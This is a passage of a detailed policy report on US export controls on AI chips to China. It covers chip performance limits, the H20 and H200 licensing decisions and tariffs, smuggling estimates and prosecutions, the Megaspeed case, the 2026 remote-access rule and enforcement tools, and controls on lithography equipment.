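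| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 896 | 6,000 | Licence | Licence | Below both |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Licence | Licence | Above both |

The interconnect column covers only connections between AI chips. Counting the ordinary ports to the rest of the server would add 64 to 128 GB/s but would not change any of the results.

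BIS clearly drew these limits around products already on sale. The A100, the best AI chip widely available in 2022, exceeded the TPP limit by 4% and met the interconnect limit exactly. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the January 2026 ceiling. Setting a limit in the gap between two products makes clear which current chips it covers, but doesn't account for the chips that companies will design next.

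### How Nvidia designed to the limits

Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the 2022 rule and the H800 a few months later. Both chips computed as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia had slowed their interconnect to 400 GB/s. Chinese engineers could partly make up for this in software. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The 2023 rule closed this route by dropping the interconnect test. It also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, whose TPP is about 5,300. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is 85% lower than the H100's and just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier began. Its processor is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the other limit of 3.2. Neither rule restricted memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 had. The H20 was therefore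 poor for training but good for running models, a use that was becoming more important as companies built systems that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. According to the Financial Times, Intel told Chinese customers that the new limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for other connections, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration quietly reversed course three months after the letter and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

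The H20 had not changed in those three months. The government had first fixed a real omission in its limits and then decided to allow sales of the chip anyway, for reasons of trade and market share. A company planning its next product could reasonably conclude that Trump's view of the sale mattered more than the technical limits.

### The 15% share of H20 revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308 chip to China. Members of Congress from both parties objected that the government would now earn money by granting licences that it had refused on security grounds.

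The arrangement also had legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that chips shipped from Taiwan to China were not exported from an American state. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

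Little money was involved because China discouraged purchases. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

### The conditions for selling the H200

Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the official reason in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

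To obtain case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that it meets a set of conditions, or promise to do so before it ships. Otherwise BIS presumes denial. The text of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security contains these requirements:

- **US sales.** The exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, along with the chip's specifications and any changes to them since launch.
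- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any existing or new American order for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The company also may not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
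- **End use.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to parties on the Entity List, and none of these may have remote access to them.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer describes how it screens its own customers. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Cloud services.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. It also may not give a prohibited party access to algorithms trained on them.
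- **Physical security.** The exporter describes how the buyer will protect the chips.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests samples from every shipment there. It chooses the samples itself and may have no financial interest in the sale.

The volume condition addresses the old problem of chips designed specifically for China. A chip with half the B200's processing power and memory bandwidth would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, below both limits. But if Nvidia sold it only in China, its export allowance would be zero because it would have no US sales. According to BIS's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, although the numbered certifications do not include this requirement.

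The cap is looser than it sounds for chips that Americans do buy, because it counts all US shipments since the product's launch. If American customers have received 1.2 million H200s over several years, Nvidia may send China 600,000 at once. The MI325X has a separate allowance. None of the conditions limits the total computing power China may obtain.

TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell processors on closely related production lines, and both chips use HBM, so the supply condition looks strict. But whether a particular order caused a delay depends on Nvidia's production plans, and BIS has to judge that largely from Nvidia's data.

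The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, which prevents a company from shipping a faster chip under the same name, but it can't determine who will use the chip. The conditions on remote users and model weights are the hardest to enforce because they apply inside Chinese data centres after Nvidia has been paid.

### The 25% tariff

The testing requirement brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to chips within narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth around those of the H200 and the MI325X, and exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses. Importers can usually reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the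 goods, but Trump ruled that out for this tariff.

A published tariff on imports gives the government a stronger legal basis than the H20 deal had, because it is neither a licence fee nor, in form, an export tax. Opponents can reply that it is an export tax in substance, since it largely exempts chips that stay in the country but applies to those bound for China. The Supreme Court has read the ban on export taxes strictly. It struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods in 1996 and a harbour charge based on the value of exports in 1998. Bringing the chips through the United States also weakens the defence available for the H20, because an H200 sent from an American laboratory to Shanghai is an export from an American state.

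The government's use of section 232 is also odd, because if imported chips endanger national security by making the country dependent on foreign factories, it makes little sense to exempt the ones Americans will use. Still, a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who has suffered harm, and the most obvious ones, Nvidia and AMD, wanted to sell to China. Competitors and members of Congress would find it harder to show that the tariff had harmed them.

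### What China bought

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had H200 approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

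Earlier press reports gave a limit of 75,000 H200s per company. The committee's records show 75,000 AI chips approved for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and the approved buyers Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under BIS's definition, so the approvals may have been lawful, but they do show that two departments reached different conclusions about the same companies. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

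China's government turned out to be stricter than the US government. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted. On 14 July Kessler testified to Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)).

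Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August by admitting the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case. But it required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). This is difficult for the buyers because BIS still presumes it will deny licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but counts as China under US export law.

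Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China that month (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The tariff on them would have been at most about $600 million.

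Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the same prices 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion or more, over six times the revenue Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold or the estimate is much too high.

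On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. BIS's January rule remains in force, so sales could resume if Nvidia and Beijing both wanted them.

Beijing's restrictions came when Chinese companies needed more computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that China's government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors in the H20, and the new rule, which sends every H200 shipment through an American laboratory, may have added to Beijing's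 suspicions.

### Whether to sell chips one generation behind

The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it. Supporters of the sales can cite the revenue and the Chinese customers that Huang wanted to keep. They can also point out that BIS's limits are fixed numbers, so the chips China may buy fall further behind American ones each year. Chinese developers already get better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and supporters can argue that with a licensed sale BIS at least learns who bought the chips, where they are and who plans to use them.

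This last argument was stronger in January than it is now. BIS restricted rented chips in November. Licensed sales serve the United States better if they replace access it can't see than if they add to it, but Chinese companies have an obvious reason to want both kinds of access.

Opponents say that a one-generation gap matters less than it seems, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. By TPP, 2.3 H200s equal one B200, though they use about 60% more electricity. That adds expense but is hardly a barrier for a country that builds power plants as fast as China does. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would match about 387,000 B200s. Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that with free access to Nvidia's chips, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". The expert witnesses shared the worry about chips but doubted that China was about to overtake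 the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). At an Information Technology Industry Council summit, Mast also argued that American and allied companies should get the best chips first, without having to compete with Chinese buyers for them, the news site MeriTalk reported.

The debate should be about how many chips China may buy, but both sides often argue about how good each chip is. Ten thousand H200s would let a Chinese company train a good model but would hardly change the balance between the two countries, while several hundred thousand might. A fixed annual ceiling on the total processing performance (TPP) of chips sold to China would address the opponents' main concern and still allow some sales, but BIS tied its cap to American purchases instead. The experience of 2026 can't show which side is right, because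 Beijing kept out most of the chips whose effects they were predicting.

### What Congress may change

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. The bill borrowed a procedure from arms sales that gives Congress notice and time to object. As introduced, it would have given lawmakers 30 days to review sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025)). In January, Mast's committee approved a chip-export bill 42 to 2 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

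Lawmakers then attached the measure to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December 2026. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

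The defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December includes the AI Overwatch Act, as well as the Chip Security Act on diversion and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, reported that Congress was likely to vote within days.

A ban on Blackwell-class chips would turn part of BIS's current policy into law, since BIS already presumes denial for the B200. Trump could not then reverse that policy with an announcement, as he did with the H20 and the H200. The ban would not by itself stop H200 sales.

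## Stopping smuggling and remote use of controlled chips

Chinese companies can use controlled American AI chips without a US licence in three ways. They can buy chips smuggled in through another country, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. Before 2026, the law made smuggling a crime and required a licence for a subsidiary's purchases, but mostly allowed renting.

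### What the law allowed before 2026

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A company in Malaysia or Singapore orders servers and names itself as the final user. Until November 2026, such an order ordinarily needed no licence. The company breaks US law when it reexports the servers to China without a licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the trade into four stages (procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from port and transshipment) and identifies 11 tactics. It concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because they underestimate how many methods smugglers have.

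In the first year of the chip controls, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could legally buy A100s for use in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this with the headquarters test in its October 2023 rule.

Chinese companies could still rent controlled chips under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons or military intelligence. But an ordinary Chinese internet company could rent as many H100s in Malaysia as it could pay for, without a smuggler's mark-up, and the operator would handle repairs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path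 of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine court records, press reports, online advertisements and trade statistics. In the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same chips, and some may have none.

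Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and counts in H100-equivalents, with an A100 counting as about a third of an H100. Indictments and investigative reporting alone pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

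Epoch AI estimated that the documented smuggled chips equaled roughly a quarter of the compute China had obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legitimate supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 35% of China's total compute at the median, with a range of 19% to 57%. Even the low end depends on nearly all the documented cases being real, and many of them are allegations that no court has tested.

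The two estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and use different units. If both medians are about right, smuggling must have grown a great deal in 2025.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importing the servers broke no Chinese law, so a smuggler had more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. If each server held eight chips and cost $300,000, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 85,000 chips. But not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a port.

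The smuggling estimates are uncertain by a factor of five, but even the low end is large compared with the legal trade. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 were perhaps 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips.

### What prosecutors have found

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration. The investigations involved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

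In one of these cases, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 5,300 to 6,400 chips. Prosecutors said others in the scheme had labeled the chips with the name of an invented company before shipping them. Federal agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

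In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through other countries and attempting to send 50 H200s and ten servers containing H100s. They allegedly used a Tampa company that presented itself as a property business.

A case brought in New York in March 2026 is far larger. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They alleged that the group set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones were in China.

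Hsu's chips amount to about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and the Florida shipments amount to much less. Catching brokers of this size may deter others, but it hardly changes China's supply. If the New York charges are true, most of the volume moves through large buyers with established suppliers, and there are far fewer of these buyers to watch than small brokers.

### Megaspeed and the delay in Washington

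Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). It rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which was generally legal at the time. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips themselves went to China.

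The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, and said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months (Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).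 That explanation fits with what happened in 2025, when the administration traded other export controls for Chinese concessions.

Nvidia's influence has also raised questions. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". Three House committees are reviewing the matter. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on the day of the listing.

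Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). As of 1 December, there were no public charges. The listing covers seven companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian units. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). The legal standard is deliberately low so that officials can act before they can prove a crime, and they had both the suspicion and the power to act for well over a year before the listing.

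### The guidance of 31 May 2026 on subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved the headquarters test for the most capable chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, so its later promise not to enforce that rule put the test in doubt. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the test still applies. BIS reasoned that its promise had never covered the licence requirement, which dated from November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule. It therefore presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, which left open penalties for sales made during the year of doubt.

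BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to continue using, storing and servicing chips already in place until further notice. The guidance did not restrict rental, so a Chinese company whose Malaysian subsidiary could not buy H200s could still rent them from a Malaysian provider.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule restricting the rental of controlled chips. The rule took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Bessent's quarrel with Lutnick over Megaspeed was already public when BIS released the text.

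The rule controls the chips by their intended use and does not make cloud computing an export. Anyone who ships them to a data centre abroad, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

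Compute is significant when the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. With an H200's TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The equivalent is 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 5,068 of its weaker H20 chips.

A cluster of 757 H200s, just under the limit, is small by the standards of frontier AI but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. With 757 H200s, the same training would take about five months instead of two. The limit would have slowed DeepSeek down without stopping it, though it constrains today's larger training runs much more.

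A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. To prevent this, BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. This rule restricts training more effectively than it restricts running finished models. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so the data centres must be linked. But a company answering users' questions can put a copy of its model in each of ten unconnected data centres and keep each one under the limit.

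The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese AI company, the operator needs a licence for the change, even though the original sale was lawful. The rule still covers chips inside a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

Operators that already provided this much compute to such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS has little direct power over a Malaysian company that already has its chips, but it can threaten to restrict future exports because the company will want new chips in a year or two.

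### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than usual risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one even if it has no Chinese customers.

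BIS reasonably assumes that American companies are easier to supervise and punish, though the New York indictment concerns the co-founder of an American company. This approach burdens honest local buyers, but it also gives the five governments a reason to police their own ports. BIS has threatened import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia and Singapore had already begun to act. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether chips had been re-exported. But both governments also want data-centre investment, and neither has a duty to enforce American law.

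### The 50% affiliates rule

A company on the Entity List can often avoid the list's restrictions by buying through a sister company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not listed. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to end this. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Their holdings are added together, so the rule covers a server dealer if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%.

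Under the 2025 truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its expansion of end-user controls for affiliates. The suspension was due to end automatically on 9 November 2026, but the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. China matched the two-month extension by continuing to suspend its own controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the extension as part of the truce.

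The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It does not cover subsidiaries of listed companies from elsewhere. Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, is registered in Singapore. If Swiftdata set up a subsidiary in the Philippines during the suspension, the listing would not automatically extend to it, and BIS would have to find the subsidiary and list it separately.

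BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure understates the rule's effect, because many companies would refuse a doubtful order rather than apply for a licence, and all of them would have to investigate who owns their customers.

### Comparing the enforcement tools

| Tool | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Staff time at chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies | The seller profits from believing the buyer, and owners can hide behind nominees |
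| End-use inspections | Trained officers abroad, and the host government's consent | A visit covers one day, and dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts boxes |
| Location verification | Software, a network of trusted servers and protection against tampering | It misses rented chips, and chips taken offline do not answer |
| Whistleblower rewards | A share of fines, and staff to sort the tips | Rewards depend on fines that the government may never collect from foreign companies |
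| More BIS staff | Salaries and training | Political superiors can still delay a decision |

Small inspections can work. Suppose an operator claims to have 10,000 chips but has sold a fifth of them. If an inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random, the chance that the operator can produce all 20 chips is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The inspector has to choose the chips and test that they are genuine, which takes more skill than walking through a data center.

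BIS is short of staff. For years it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress gave the agency about $235 million for 2026, roughly 5% of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia hardware. More officers would probably repay their cost many times over, but they would not have fixed the Megaspeed case, because BIS staff had found the company in 2024 and the delay came later.

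Location verification would narrow the search for smuggled chips. A trusted server in Singapore, for example, sends a challenge to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its holder could add a delay to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem nearer.

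A determined smuggler might extract the chip's key and use it on another machine in Malaysia to respond to location checks in the chip's place, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering. Disconnecting the chip is simpler, but if all of a buyer's chips stop responding, inspectors know to start with that buyer, so location checks and inspections would work much better together. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but installing it is optional, and smugglers presumably won't do so.

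Whistleblowers can reveal facts that can't be learned from chips or inspections, such as who really owns a company and what its managers intended. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a tip about $160 million of chips could in theory lead to a $320 million fine and earn the whistleblower at least $32 million. But an employee in Malaysia might reasonably doubt that the US government would ever collect the fine.

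### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act will become law if Congress passes and Trump signs the defence bill that contains it. The version introduced in May 2025 would require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days and oblige exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted.

The Remote Access Security Act has made less progress. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but the Senate has not. Sponsors of the Senate version include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden (Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The act is not among the three chip bills in the defence package.

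The act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, not only the shipment of chips for that purpose. This matters for data centres in the United States because the November rule applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents H200s in Virginia. A statute would also strengthen BIS's position in court if an operator argued that the agency had reversed its 2009 position without authority from Congress.

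### Industry's objections

Huang's May 2025 claim that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion can no longer be defended after Hsu's guilty plea and the later indictments. Huang had pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. Racks that large are hard to hide, but the chips in the prosecutions were mostly in ordinary servers or on separate cards.

Nvidia's case against mandatory tracking is stronger. The company argues that any built-in control creates a weakness that hackers could exploit and gives foreign customers a reason to distrust American chips. This is a good argument against a remote "kill switch", but a weaker one against location checks, which only require a chip to answer a signed message. Nvidia considers such a service safe enough to offer in its own software. Customers might still object if the check were mandatory.

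Data-centre operators complain that the change is unfair. Many signed contracts and borrowed money when BIS's published position was that renting out compute needed no licence. They now have 90 days to get one, and BIS has also made claims about the legality of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster call "contestable". Case-by-case review softens the change for operators with harmless customers, but an operator may still miss the deadline because BIS takes too long over its application. That is hard to defend, and BIS could fix it by letting services continue while an application is pending.

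American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that restricting remote access would probably also limit innovation in the United States, since cloud companies would lose customers and spend more on checking the ones they keep. The high threshold and the exemption for recommender systems reduce this harm, because most customers never rent close to 758 H200s at once. For those who do, a cloud company already has to arrange power, networking and payment months ahead, and it can ask who owns the customer at the same time. Resellers are harder to check because they rent a large block of chips and divide it among clients who never deal with the data centre's operator.

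## Controlling the machines, memory and foundries that make AI chips

China could escape American controls on finished chips by making enough good chips of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argued that equipment controls were central to stopping China from using an "independent and controllable" chip industry to modernise its armed forces. The United States therefore restricts the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, and the foreign foundries that might make chips for China.

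### How machine controls differ from chip controls

Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips. A cloud company that cannot buy new AI chips falls behind within a year or so, but a factory that cannot buy new machines keeps producing with the ones it has, often for twenty years. It loses the chance to expand and to move to a better process. Chinese companies also had time to stock up. The House select committee on China found in October 2025 that these companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on machines from the world's five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, and most of those sales were legal.

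Selling a machine by mistake is also harder to undo. AI chips are outdated in about five years, but a machine helps make new chips every year, and once it is sold Washington can only cut off parts and repairs. Refusing a sale can also have lasting effects, because a factory that has tuned its process to a Chinese tool has little reason to go back to an American one.

One ASML lithography machine of the kind China relies on can do the lithography for about half a million Huawei AI chips a year, on the assumptions worked through at the end of this section. In steady use, the machine can manage perhaps 4,000 exposures a day, each covering a whole wafer. By ASML's count, a wafer at the 7-nanometre generation needs about 34 exposures, so one machine can handle roughly 43,000 wafers a year. The factory would still need many other tools to make the chips.

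### Lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and are called immersion machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One immersion exposure can print lines about 38 nanometres wide. For finer patterns, the factory splits a layer into several exposures and must align each with the last to within a few nanometres. This takes time, and every misalignment ruins chips.

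The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, ship one to China. ASML also dominates immersion machines, with Nikon a distant second. US rules sort these by how precisely they align one exposure with the next. Exporters need a licence to send machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better anywhere in China, and to send those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres to an advanced plant there. The Netherlands has required its own licences for the more accurate group since September 2023 and for two older models since September 2024.

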